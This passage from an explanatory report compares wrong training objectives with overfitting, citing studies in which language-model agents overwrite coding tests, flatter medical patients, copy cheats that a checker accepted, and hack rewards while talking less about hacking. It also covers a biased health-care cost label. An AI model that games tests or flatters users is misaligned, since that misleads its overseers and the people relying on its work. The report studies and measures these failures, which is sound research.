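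Direct repairs to training have worked better. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* trained the small model Qwen3-4B in two environments, one where it could overwrite coding tests and one that partly rewarded it for flattering medical patients. The researchers tried punishing detected cheating and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable. With the best of these methods, the model performed about as well as one trained in an environment it couldn't exploit.

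Cheating can also spread within one conversation, without further training. Vaid gave agents two programming problems in a row. Of the agents that had seen the system accept a cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of agents whose first problem came with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the rate was 39%. Starting again with a new agent removed most of the effect in this experiment, but it would not have fixed the checker that accepted the cheat.

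### Acting on the wrong explanation

No team in these cases reported collecting more data or retraining a system before discovering that the target was wrong. The closest evidence comes from researchers who tried both fixes and found that retraining on local cost data did not help Black patients, but changing the label did. In automated program repair, developers added generated tests to stop overfitting, and some of those tests copied their expected answers from the faulty program.

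A team can also make the opposite error and rewrite a sound objective when the fault lies in sampling or tuning. The health-care experiment gives some idea of the loss. Suppose an insurer really wanted to find the patients who would cost the most, and its model did badly because it had too few records. If the insurer replaced the cost label with chronic conditions, the table suggests that its top group would account for 12.1% of all costs instead of 16.5%, so it would miss about a quarter of the spending it could have found with the original label.

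This error is easy to make when results vary between training runs. Suppose a team's reward is fine, but one unlucky run goes badly. The team tries five new rewards, all as good as the original, and trains one agent on each. Even if it also reruns the original, there is a five in six chance that one of the new rewards scores highest. The team will probably change the reward and believe that this fixed the problem. Running each reward several times would make the mistake less likely, but Booth and colleagues' study of reward design shows that even averages over ten runs can be unreliable.

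Kimi K2.5 did not learn to cheat in one of Yudelson and Ivanov's environments. They said this may have been because they had trouble finding good training settings for Kimi. Had they not considered this, they might have blamed the environment and redesigned it.

### Which costs have researchers measured?

The harms fall into three groups. Those that have been measured mostly come from faulty objectives and tests, or from repairs that only appeared to work. None is known to have happened because a team mistook a wrong objective for overfitting.

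| Type of cost | What researchers measured | What remains unmeasured |
|---|---|---|
| Wasted work | Two models in *Countdown-Code* stopped improving once they began to cheat, and two got worse | The time and money that teams spend on more data when the measure is wrong |
| False confidence | In Google's run, talk of hacking fell by 61% while signs of hacking rose by 26% | How often misleading results change a decision to release or buy a model |
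| Harm to users | Black patients were 17.7% of automatic selections, against 46.5% in the simulation without the gap | The effect on patients' health, and the number of people harmed by the GPT-4o update |

The health effect would be the easiest of these gaps to fill. The number of patients an algorithm overlooks matters only if the programme helps them, and Obermeyer and colleagues did not measure how much it helps. A health system with more eligible patients than places could assign some of the places by lottery and, a year later, compare the patients who were offered places with those who were not. Multiplying the average benefit by the number of overlooked patients would give a rough estimate of the total benefit they missed because of the wrong label.
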